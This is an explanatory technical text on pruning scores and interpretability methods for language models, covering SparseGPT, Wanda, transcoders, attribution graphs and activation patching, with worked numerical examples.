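The full Hessian of a language model with 7 billion weights would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to compute. SparseGPT instead applies the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula to one layer at a time, replacing the network's loss with the squared error of the layer's output. This error is exactly quadratic in the weights, so the formula is exact for a single deletion. The Hessian then depends only on the layer's inputs. Its diagonal entries are the squared norms ‖a_i‖², and its off-diagonal entries are cross terms such as a₁·a₂. Without the off-diagonal entries, SparseGPT would rank weights the same way as Wanda.

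Each target loses a different set of weights, so an exact solution would require a separate matrix inversion for each. SparseGPT instead works through the sources in a fixed order and adjusts only the weights from sources it has not yet reached. All targets can then share one sequence of inverses, and pruning a model with 175 billion parameters takes about four hours on one GPU.

When we apply the formula to the identical sources with weights +1 and −1, the Hessian has 100 in all four positions and so has no inverse. The usual solution is to add a small constant to the diagonal. With a constant of 1, the estimated squared error from deleting the first edge drops from 100 to about 2, and the update changes the other weight from −1 to about −0.01. SparseGPT can then delete the second edge with almost no additional error.

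Adjusting the surviving weights matters most at high sparsity. Sun and colleagues tried this on LLaMA-7B after Wanda had chosen which weights to delete. The adjustment brought no benefit at 50% sparsity, but at 70% it lowered perplexity from 84.50 to 29.65, which was still far worse than the original model's perplexity.

### Recent comparisons

Newer tests also show a gap between SparseGPT and Wanda at high sparsity. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) reports scores of 75.79 for SparseGPT and 62.50 for Wanda at 60% sparsity, where higher is better. In another of its comparisons, where both methods used calibration text with a large share of mathematics, the averages over four measures were 35.50 for magnitude pruning, 64.63 for Wanda and 71.43 for SparseGPT. Activations account for most of the improvement over magnitude pruning here, but SparseGPT clearly leads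 Wanda, unlike in the LLaMA perplexities at 60% sparsity. SparseGPT's results also varied more with the choice of calibration text, plausibly because the text affects both which weights it deletes and how it adjusts the rest.

*Wanda++* (Yang et al., 2025) adds gradients to Wanda's score. These are computed within each transformer block and measure how sensitive the block's output is to each weight. The method also adjusts the weights to bring the pruned block's output closer to the original. Together, these changes improved perplexity by up to 32% over Wanda, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the change to the score.

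Wanda scores the query and key matrices of an attention head separately. The head determines where to attend by multiplying a query vector from one position by key vectors from others, so the effect of a query weight depends on the keys. *QK-Wanda* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) therefore scores the two matrices together. Across 15 models, it reduced the error in the query-key products by an average of 60% compared with Wanda when both methods removed half of the query and key weights.

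The effect on the models' performance was much less consistent. On Llama 2 70B, with 80% of the query and key weights removed, perplexity on Wikipedia text fell by 20.3% and average accuracy rose by 5.94 percentage points. Gains on other models varied, and Ilin and Richtárik conclude that local error is a limited predictor of a model's quality. This limitation affects every method in the family, including SparseGPT, because a layer's squared error is the same for all changes of the same size, whether or not later layers respond to them.

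### Pruning and circuit analysis have different aims

Wanda's success shows that the score can find many weights that can be removed from a model with little average damage. Researchers use circuit analysis to find which edges carry a particular behaviour, whereas Wanda's score takes behaviour into account only through the choice of calibration text.

An edge can matter a great deal for one behaviour and very little on average. Suppose a source has an activation of 10 on one token in 10,000, and the model depends on it only for those tokens. Its average squared activation is 0.01. A source with a constant activation of 0.2 has an average of 0.04, so if the weights are equal, Wanda will delete the edge from the rare source first. Perplexity on general text will hardly change, but the rare behaviour may disappear.

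Averages can hide uneven damage on ordinary benchmarks too. When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B with Wanda, its mean accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2%. Accuracy fell by about 4 points on yes-or-no reading questions and about 11 on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Results on single tasks are noisy, so the exact difference may not be reliable.

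Pruning a network and describing how it works also require different treatment of redundant edges. If two edges carry the same signal, a pruning method should delete one and, if necessary, strengthen the other, whereas a description of how the original network works should include both.

Some researchers, including Gao and colleagues, use pruning to find circuits, but they change what it optimises. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) say in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* that they aim to explain speech models, not compress them. Their method learns which weights and edges to keep, and it rewards a circuit for reproducing the model's answers on a task and for leaving the rest of the model close to chance. Ordinary pruning doesn't require the rest to perform badly, because whether the deleted weights could also have done the task doesn't affect the compressed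 model.

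## Scoring connections between features in language models

Wanda scores weights that the model already stores. Two features in a language model rarely have a stored weight between them, because features are directions rather than neurons and may be many layers apart. So researchers have to construct a weight before they can multiply it by an activation.

### A weight for each pair of features

The residual stream causes little difficulty because it only adds vectors together. MLP layers are harder because a signal from a feature in the layer's input to a feature in its output passes through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. We could multiply the earlier feature's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the later feature's activation changes as the earlier one's changes. But a connection scored this way has no fixed weight because, as Dunefsky and colleagues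 point out, the gradient depends on which neurons the input activates.

They therefore replace each MLP layer with a transcoder, a much wider layer that learns to imitate it using only a few active features at a time:

feature activations: z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output: W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the MLP layer's input. Each feature has an encoder vector (its row of W_enc) and a decoder vector (its column of W_dec). The feature's pre-activation is the dot product of its encoder vector with x, plus a bias. If the feature is active, the transcoder adds the feature's decoder vector, multiplied by the feature's activation, to the residual stream.

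For a source s and a target t in a later layer, at the same token position, the score is

contribution: c_st = a_s × (d_s · e_t)

where a_s is the source's activation, d_s is its decoder vector and e_t is the target's encoder vector. The dot product is the virtual weight between the two features. It is large when the source adds to the stream in the direction that the target measures. If the virtual weight is −0.1 and the source's activation is 4, the source lowers the target's pre-activation by 0.4.

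Dunefsky and colleagues call the activation the input-dependent factor and the dot product the input-invariant factor. The dot product exists for every pair of features, including pairs that are inactive on the current prompt. Suppose an experiment on one input shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. That result doesn't establish whether a feature for English surnames would do the same, but the virtual weights give some indication.

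The same calculation works for tokens. The dot product of a feature's encoder vector with a token's embedding is the amount the token would directly add to the feature's pre-activation. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature seems to detect surnames from Poland and nearby countries.

These fixed weights are less reliable for features that depend on context. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) found in *Circuit Insights* that many strong virtual weights matched the connections a model used on relevant inputs, but some did not hold in other contexts. They therefore describe a feature using only its unusually large weights, and keep a token in the description only if a forward pass confirms that it activates the feature.

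### Replacing the MLP layers

Attribution graphs extend the score from pairs of features to a model's whole computation on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, presents such graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The graphs use cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature has one encoder vector but a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer. The reconstructed output of an MLP layer is the sum of contributions from features in that layer and all earlier ones. To find the virtual weight between two features, we add up the source's decoder vectors for all layers before the target's layer, then take the dot product of this sum with the target's encoder vector.

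Cross-layer features shorten paths through the graph. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a model with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a chain of seven edges linking only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in layer 1. In a pair of graphs for the same prompt, the average path from input to output was 2.3 edges long with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

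Each score takes little computation, but training the features takes a lot. The researchers estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for a 2-billion-parameter model would take about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end GPU. Training one with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,844 hours.

Even a large transcoder imitates the MLP layers imperfectly. The best one for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token, and its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. When the researchers ran the model with this transcoder in place of its MLP layers, its most likely next token matched the original model's in only half of the test cases. (They had left out tokens that the original model predicted with high confidence, which would have been easier to match.)

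To study a particular prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model, which removes the remaining differences on that prompt. They run the original model and record its internal values. At each layer and token position, they subtract the transcoder's reconstruction from the MLP layer's true output and add the difference back as a constant vector. This vector becomes an error node in the graph. It can contribute to later nodes, but it has no incoming edges because nothing in the graph explains its origin.

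They also freeze the attention patterns, the weights that determine how much information each head takes from each position. A frozen head always combines the same positions in the same proportions, so its output is a linear function of its input. They also freeze the denominators that rescale the residual stream before each layer. The only nonlinearities left are the features' activation functions, and every activation and logit is the same as in the original run.

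### From features to edges

The nodes of an attribution graph are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features at each position, the error nodes and the most likely output logits. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

A_st = a_s × w_st

where w_st is the sum over all linear paths from the source to the target. If the two features are at the same position, one path runs straight along the residual stream and contributes the virtual weight. Other paths pass through attention heads, which is the only way for a signal to reach a different position. A head multiplies the source's decoder vector by a fixed matrix and by the frozen attention weight. Its part of w_st is the dot product of the resulting vector with the target's encoder vector. This part changes from prompt to prompt, even though the trained matrices do not.

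For example, suppose feature P at an earlier position has an activation of 2. An attention head takes information from that position with a weight of 0.6, and P's decoder vector, once transformed by the head's matrix, has a dot product of 1 with T's encoder vector. Then w is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and the edge from P to T is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Suppose T also receives −0.4 from the feature described earlier (Q) and 0.2 from an error node (E). If there are no other inputs and no bias, T's pre-activation is 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.0.

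The edges add up in this way for any target. In the local replacement model, the vector from which T takes its input is a sum of vectors, one for each earlier embedding, active feature and error node. The dot product of an encoder vector with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products, and each of these is an edge. Therefore

h_t = Σ_s A_st + b_t

where h_t is the target's pre-activation and b_t collects any bias terms. This is the same equation as for an ordinary unit, with features in place of neurons and constructed weights in place of stored ones. It also applies to logits, which have no activation function. In the 18-layer model's graph for a prompt about which sport Michael Jordan plays, features related to basketball have positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit.

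### Computing the edges with a backward pass

On the order of a hundred features are active at each position, so even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Because scoring every path separately would be slow, the algorithm finds all the edges into one target with a single backward pass, the procedure that normally computes gradients for training.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) describe an algorithm that starts with the target's encoder vector at the target's input and sends it backwards through the model. A stop-gradient operation treats the attention patterns, normalisation denominators and feature activations as constants, so the vector travels back to earlier locations along every remaining linear path. At the source's location, the dot product of the resulting vector with the source's decoder vector is w_st, and multiplying w_st by the source's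 activation gives the edge. In the example, w_st is 0.6 for P, and multiplying it by P's activation of 2 gives 1.2.

Stopping the gradient at feature activations blocks any path through another feature. If feature P activates feature T and T raises a logit, the edge from P to the logit leaves out the effect through T. Edges therefore measure direct effects, and the algorithm has to combine them to account for longer paths.

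For a logit, the starting vector is the token's unembedding vector (the column of the output matrix that produces its logit) minus the average of these vectors over the vocabulary. The edge then measures how much a source raises that token's logit relative to the average logit. Subtracting the average removes contributions that raise all logits equally, which don't affect the model's probabilities.

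The total computation grows with the number of targets. Hanna and Ameisen save memory by computing incoming edges for at most 7,500 features, choosing the most influential ones as the graph grows. The process took a few seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

### From edges to influence

How much an edge matters to the output depends on both its size and the importance of the feature it leads into, so *Circuit Tracing* combines edges into a measure of how strongly each node influences the logits. It first takes the absolute value of every edge and divides it by the total for that edge's target, so that each target's inputs sum to 1.

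| Source | Edge into T | Share of T's input after normalising |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1.2 | 0.67 |
| Q | −0.4 | 0.22 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.11 |

This step discards the sign. Q inhibits T, but the shares would be the same if Q's edge were +0.4 and T's pre-activation were 1.8 instead of 1.0. Another option is to set negative edges to zero, which gives P a share of 0.86 and E a share of 0.14. Q is then assigned no influence through T, although removing Q would raise T's pre-activation from 1.0 to 1.4.

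Unlike signed shares, however, absolute shares stay stable when contributions nearly cancel, because none can exceed 100%.

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and one node's influence on another is the sum over all paths between them. Let Â be the matrix of normalised edges, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The entries of Â² give the total strength of all paths with two edges, those of Â³ cover paths with three edges, and so on. The full influence matrix is

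Â + Â² + Â³ + … = (I − Â)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The graph has no loops, so the series on the left eventually reaches zero, and the formula on the right gives the whole sum at once.

Suppose that a logit L takes 0.6 of its normalised input from T, 0.1 directly from P and 0.3 directly from E. P's influence on L is then

0.1 + 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.50

Four-fifths of this comes from the path through T. Q has an influence of 0.22 × 0.6 = 0.13, although it has no direct edge to L. If the graph includes several logits, the algorithm averages a node's influence on them, weighted by each token's probability.

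The calculation ignores signs, so it adds the strengths of paths that oppose each other. If P raised L by one route and lowered it equally by another, P would have no net effect in a linear model, but its influence score could still be high. Influence is best understood as the amount of signal that passes through a node, regardless of whether that signal raises or lowers the output.

The influence scores also measure how much of the output the graph can trace back to the prompt. Apart from biases, all signals begin at either a token embedding or an error node, so the influences of these nodes on a logit sum to 1. The embeddings' share is the replacement score. For one prompt, which the model completes with "telephone", the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders of the same total size. Error nodes therefore supplied about 39% of the influence even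 in the better graph.

A second measure, the completeness score, gives credit for partial explanations. It reflects how much of each node's input comes from features and embeddings instead of errors, with more weight on influential nodes. The same two graphs scored 0.80 and 0.78. Cross-layer features thus made little difference to how well the graph explained individual nodes, but a large difference to how much of the signal could be traced back to the input.

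### Pruning the graph

An unpruned graph is far too large for a person to read. The pruning algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the logits and, by default, keeps the highest-ranked nodes that together account for 80% of the total. It then recalculates influence within the smaller graph and gives each remaining edge the score

edge score = normalised edge × influence of its target

and keeps the edges that account for 98% of the total. (For an edge into a logit, the token's probability takes the place of the target's influence.) An edge thus needs both a large share of its target's input and an influential target to rank highly. Optimal Brain Damage also takes the target's importance into account, but it derives this from the curvature of the loss, whereas influence comes from the other edges in the graph.

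Pruning with these settings typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. The Anthropic researchers chose the thresholds by hand. They show what different node thresholds do to the graph for a prompt in which the model completes an acronym:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
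| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 95% to 80% removes about three-quarters of the nodes and lowers completeness by 0.17. The next step removes only 28 nodes but lowers completeness by another 0.12. Inputs from pruned nodes count as errors in these scores. The scores are computed entirely from the graph, so they don't show whether the original model could still complete the acronym using only the remaining nodes.

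The last simplification depends on human judgement. The model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, and the researchers grouped them into one "supernode" because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. The finished diagram shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the right letters, and from there to the output. Diagrams like this often leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as one indicating that the prompt is a maths problem. The researchers deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour the selected parts explain.

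### What the graph is exact about

The edges exactly describe the local replacement model on one prompt. The edges into each feature sum to its pre-activation, and the model produces the same logits as the original model. The error nodes guarantee this agreement, so it is not evidence that the features are right. A transcoder that always output zero would also reproduce the logits exactly, but its error nodes would contain the entire output of every MLP layer, and the graph would show nothing about how those layers work.

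The two models can diverge as soon as something changes. For any input x to an MLP layer,

MLP(x) = transcoder(x) + error(x)

In the local replacement model, the error keeps the value it had on the original prompt. In the original model, if suppressing a feature changes x, the error changes too, along with the normalisation and possibly the attention patterns. The graph predicts the effect of the suppression correctly only if these changes are small or cancel out. *Circuit Tracing* compares this to approximating a curve by a straight line near one point.

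A graph's claims about direct edges are the most reliable. If we hold the attention patterns, the normalisation and all intervening MLP outputs fixed in the original model, changing a feature's contribution to the stream must change the target's pre-activation by the amount the edge predicts, because only linear steps lie between them. If a graph shows P exciting T, and T exciting a logit, an experiment on P is almost guaranteed to confirm the first step, but whether the effect reaches the logit depends on how the original MLP layers respond. The researchers therefore treat graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. The results mostly agree with the graph for the first few layers and agree less well in later ones.

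A graph can describe the wrong mechanism even when its edges are exact, as in the Copenhagen example. With per-layer transcoders, features for Copenhagen activate a feature for Denmark, and the two groups then reinforce each other through later layers. The graph built from cross-layer features is shorter because it omits this interaction. If the interaction does occur in the original model, the shorter graph misrepresents the model's computation, even though the activations and logits match.

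Error nodes can also hide the mechanism altogether. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace which parts of the request had activated the features for refusal. Transcoders learn mostly from ordinary text, so they are likely to reconstruct a model's activity poorly on prompts like this one.

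### Tools and recent extensions

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library that computes, prunes and displays attribution graphs, and lets users change features to test a hypothesis. Users need only a prompt, a supported model and its transcoders, whereas earlier software also required a dataset and a metric. Users can also choose a target, such as the difference between two logits, which many patching experiments use as their metric. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced the library together with a web interface on Neuronpedia, where people can generate and explore graphs without writing code. PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, the library's page on the Python package index, lists transcoders for OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS and for Google's Gemma-3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

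Hanna and Ameisen used the library to study planning in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Given the words "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should output "an" if it is going to output "accountant" next. In the largest model they traced, features for "accountant" were already active before the article. In the graphs, these features connected to features that promote the correct article, which in turn connected to the output.

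To test this path, the researchers set the planning features to zero in prompts that the models had completed correctly, which lowered the probability of "an". On prompts where the models had failed, multiplying the same features by five raised it. Both effects were much weaker when the researchers held all other features constant. Most of the effect of "accountant" on "an" therefore travels through intermediate features, and the direct edge from "accountant" to the logit would have understated its importance. The interventions did almost nothing when the correct article was "a", probably because the models favour "a" by default and rely less on planning features to choose it.

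Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, applied the method to a 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model that accepts images and text. An image encoder turns each picture into 256 tokens, which pass through the language model alongside the words, so the formula for an edge stays the same. Features that respond to image tokens are harder to label than those that respond to words. Yang and colleagues made heat maps showing where the image encoder had attended in each picture, and human experts used these to interpret the features and assemble the circuits.

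They removed edges whose absolute weight fell below a threshold, regardless of the target's influence. This keeps the original weight-times-activation ranking but could discard a small edge into an important feature. They also ran their interventions with the transcoders in place of the MLP layers. Such tests can show whether a circuit works as described in the replacement model, but they are weaker evidence about the original model, whose MLP layers might respond differently to the same change.

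## How activation patching measures a connection, and why the rankings differ

Activation patching measures the importance of a connection by experiment. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies part of the internal state of one run into the other, and records how the output changes. Patching often ranks connections differently from the weight-times-activation score, even when both are computed correctly, because the two methods measure different things.

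### Two runs and a patch

The researcher starts with two prompts that differ in one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A suitable second prompt is "The Louvre is in". The first prompt, which shows the behaviour, produces the clean run, and the altered prompt produces the corrupted run. The experiment then has four steps:

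1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the metric, such as the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite the output of one component, such as an MLP layer, with its saved value from the corrupted run.
4. Let all later layers compute as usual, and compare the metric with its value in step 2.

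Since everything downstream of the component can respond, the result is the component's total effect.

The second prompt determines which parts of the model the experiment can find. The Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language but not the landmark, so patching from it locates the parts that represent the language. To find the parts that select which fact about the landmark to recall, we can patch between two English prompts, one that should be completed with the Colosseum's city and the other with its country.

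Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust the logit difference more than other metrics. The logits are almost a linear function of the residual stream, so a component's contribution to the logit difference depends little on what the others contribute. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference can still mislead when we copy clean values into a corrupted run. In that run, the model probably favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower that answer's logit and look like an improvement. Checking the two logits separately helps to reveal this.

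### Patching a single edge

Overwriting a component's output affects every later component that takes input from it. To test a single edge, we have to change only what one target receives. This is easy in a transformer because a target's input is a sum of earlier outputs. For an edge from source A to target B, Lieberum and colleagues subtract A's original output from the sum and add its output from the other run:

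patched input to B = x − A(clean) + A(corrupted)

Here x is B's input in the clean run, before normalisation. All other targets still receive A(clean). The edge's causal effect, as Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) define it in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, is

effect = |metric with the edge patched − metric in the clean run|

Patching a chosen edge or path, rather than a whole component, is known as path patching. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it to find the circuit that Katz and Belinkov's flow graphs partly matched, which GPT-2 small uses to end a sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". In Wang and colleagues' corrupted prompts, three unrelated names took the place of the originals, so no name was the right answer. For a path from one attention head to a later target, they used four forward passes:

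1. Run the corrupted prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt and save the activations.
3. Run the clean prompt with the chosen head set to its corrupted output and all other heads held at their clean outputs. Save the value that the target would have in this run.
4. Run the clean prompt again with only the target set to the saved value, and let everything after it respond.

The third pass blocks routes through other attention heads but not through MLP layers, which recompute their outputs. An "edge" between two heads therefore includes any signal that passes between them through an MLP layer. Attribution graphs hold the activity of MLP features fixed, so their edges exclude these signals. Two methods can score an edge differently simply because they define it differently.

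Wang and colleagues applied this procedure to the path from each head to the logits, averaging over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Only a few heads in the final layers had a large effect. Patching three of them sharply reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", while patching two others increased it. The researchers then looked for earlier heads that affected the inputs of these, and worked backwards until they had a circuit of 26 heads.

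Path patching can also distinguish mechanisms that look identical when we patch whole components. Suppose patching component A changes the output. A might act only through component B, or it might act directly while B amplifies its signal. Patching the direct edge from A to the output has an effect only in the second case.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised the method to any set of paths. They rewrite the network so that each path from input to output has its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their output to a running total, the result is

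output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

If all four copies are equal, the network computes its usual output. Changing x₃ alone affects only the signal that passes through both layers. Changing several copies together tests whether a whole set of paths is unimportant.

They used this to test an explanation of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. For example, once "Nathan" has appeared, these heads help the model follow a later "N" with "athan". On their scale, 0% means an explanation is no better than assuming the heads don't matter, and 100% means it matches the original model's loss on every example. In a small two-layer model, the simplest explanation scored 28.2%. A revised version, which mainly added paths through other first-layer heads, scored 48.6%, so a plausible list of edges can miss more than half of the effect.

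### The cost, and a greedy search

For each pair of prompts, activation patching needs a clean run, a corrupted run and then another forward pass for every edge tested. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) use a graph of GPT-2 small with about 32,000 edges. Testing every edge on 100 pairs of prompts would take about 3.2 million patched passes, while collecting the activations to score the same edges would take 100 ordinary passes.

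Testing components in pairs takes even more computation. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026), in *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, calculate that the number of passes grows with the square of the number of nodes, so they tested only some pairs in a pilot study. Pairs chosen by two correlation measures that take less computation had average influences of 0.37 and 0.31, compared with 0.12 for randomly chosen pairs.

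Conmy and colleagues automated the search for a circuit with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. For each edge into the current node, ACDC does the following:

1. Replace the edge's signal with its corrupted value, keeping the corrupted values on all edges it has already removed.
2. Measure how far the output probabilities are from the full model's, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
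3. If this distance has grown by less than a threshold, τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. The published algorithm tests each edge only once, so the number of passes grows in proportion to the number of edges, although Syed and colleagues describe the required compute as exponential in the number of nodes.

In one test, GPT-2 small had to continue sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. The agreement is encouraging, but Conmy and colleagues caution that circuits found by hand probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. ACDC tended to miss heads that lower the correct answer's logit. On the "Mary" task, it found none of these heads when it used the logit difference as its metric, and it found them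 only at very small thresholds when it used KL divergence.

The search is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders an edge after removing it. Each test therefore depends on which edges ACDC has already removed, and in one experiment the order of testing changed the result. For example, if two edges carry the same signal, ACDC may remove whichever one it tests first and keep the other.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task, varying how common the copied tokens were. The circuits contained different edges, even when the researchers repeated the extraction under the same conditions. Yet edges found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared across most conditions achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.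 An edge's absence from one ACDC circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it, and a score that disagrees with one of these circuits might agree with another.

They also found that a common way of checking circuits can hide missing edges. Some researchers keep every outgoing edge of each source in the circuit, not just the edges the algorithm selected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

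### What to put in place of the signal

The simplest replacement value is zero. Wang and colleagues object that zero is arbitrary, because later components may depend on a source's average activation as if it were part of their bias. In their experiments, zeroing gave noisy results.

Replacing a signal with its average over a set of inputs keeps whatever is constant across them and removes whatever varies. If an attention head always outputs a name, the average preserves the information that the output is a name but not which name. The choice of inputs therefore determines what is removed. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three different names. In the original prompts one name appears twice, and averaging over those would have preserved this repetition, which the model uses to choose its answer.

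The third option is to resample, taking the value from a run on another input, as in the patching experiments above. Conmy and colleagues prefer this method, citing the argument that zeros and averages both take a model too far from activations that could occur.

However, resampling isn't always better. Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on two tiny transformers that they had compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly at any positive threshold when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with values from other inputs. This may be partly because resampling cannot detect a component that has the same output on the original and replacement inputs.

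An older way to create the corrupted run is to add random noise to the clean prompt's embeddings. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the results are very sensitive to the amount of noise, and with slightly too little, the model can still answer correctly. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that, in models with up to 6 billion parameters, changing the corruption method or the metric can change the conclusions.

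### Breaking a behaviour and restoring it

Noising copies corrupted values into a clean run to test whether a signal is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising copies clean values into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour.

Suppose C is active only when A and B are both active, and the corrupted prompt turns both off. Noising either one turns C off, so noising detects both sources. Denoising only one of them has no effect because the other is still off. If C instead needs only one of the two, denoising either source restores C, but noising one has no effect while the other remains active.

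Denoising can also make a late component look like the whole mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the behaviour, because its clean value already reflects the head's output. Noising shows that the head and both words are also necessary.

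### The three sources again

The difference between patching and the score is easiest to see in the earlier example. Target T has three sources, A, B and C, with weights of 2, 0.5 and −1.5. Let the network's output be ReLU(T), and suppose the sources have these activations:

| Source | Clean run | Corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 5.8 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

The output is 3.5 in the clean run and 2.9 − 1.5 = 1.4 in the corrupted run. Patching an edge changes the target's pre-activation by

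w × (a_corrupted − a_clean)

For A this is 2 × (0 − 1) = −2. For B it is 0.5 × (5.8 − 6) = −0.1, and for C it is zero. T stays positive in every case, so the output changes by the same amounts, and A accounts for almost all of the difference between the two outputs. Patching therefore ranks the edges A, B, C, with effects of 2.0, 0.1 and 0, while the score ranks them B, A, C, with values of 3, 2 and 1.5.

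This discrepancy arises because the score uses B's whole activation of 6, whereas patching uses only the difference of 0.2 between the runs. The score also ignores what happens after the target. To see the effect of this, add a second unit, U, beside T. U is a ReLU unit that takes input only from B, with a weight of 2, and its activation reaches the output with a weight of 0.01:

output = ReLU(T) + 0.01 × U

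In the clean run, U's activation is 12, so the score of the edge from B to U is also 12, by far the highest in the network. Yet setting this edge to zero lowers the output by only 0.12. Patching it lowers U's activation from 12 to 11.6 and changes the output by 0.004.

The table shows the size of the change in the output for each edge. We compute the averages as if the two runs were the whole dataset.

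| Edge | Score | Replaced with zero | Replaced with the average | Patched from the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to T | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B to T | 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| C to T | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B to U | 12 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

The edge from B to U falls from first place to last when we replace its signal with zero and measure the output instead of the target. The rest of the network causes this entire change in rank. The edge from B to T then loses first place solely because we replace its signal with a value from the other run instead of zero.

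We could instead multiply each weight by the difference between the two activations, which takes only two forward passes and correctly ranks the three edges into T. But the edge into U would still score 0.4, ahead of the edge from B to T at 0.1, so we would also need to know how strongly the output responds to each target. Gradient-based methods estimate this.

The direction of patching can matter too. If we give T a bias of −3 and leave U out, the output is 0.5 in the clean run and zero in the corrupted run, where T's pre-activation is −1.6. Noising the edge from B lowers the output by 0.1. Denoising it raises T's pre-activation only to −1.5, so the output stays at zero. The edge's score is 3 throughout.

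### Always-on units

B is an always-on unit, meaning its activation is large on every input and hardly varies. Such a unit can be necessary for a behaviour without helping to distinguish between inputs.

Suppose T's bias is back at zero and the model gives a certain answer only when its output is above 2. It gives this answer in the clean run, where the output is 3.62, but not in the corrupted run, where it is about 1.52. Setting the edge from B to T to zero lowers the clean output to 0.62, so the model no longer gives the answer. Patching the edge lowers the clean output only to 3.52, so the answer doesn't change. B contributes 3.0 to T in the clean run, and 2.9 of that is also present in the corrupted run. The score counts the full 3.0, whereas patching measures only the 0.1 difference.

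C's contribution is exactly the same in both runs. It lowers T by 1.5 each time, but patching can't detect it at all.

Language models contain many parts like this. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that process which leader the prompt names. It can't find components that only establish that the answer should be a country, because these do the same thing on both prompts.

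Positional information is another case. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues swapped the tokens in a prompt, which did not change the signals that encode each token's position, so the researchers could leave these signals out of the paths they tested. But one head in their induction circuit attends to the previous token, which it could hardly do without positional information.

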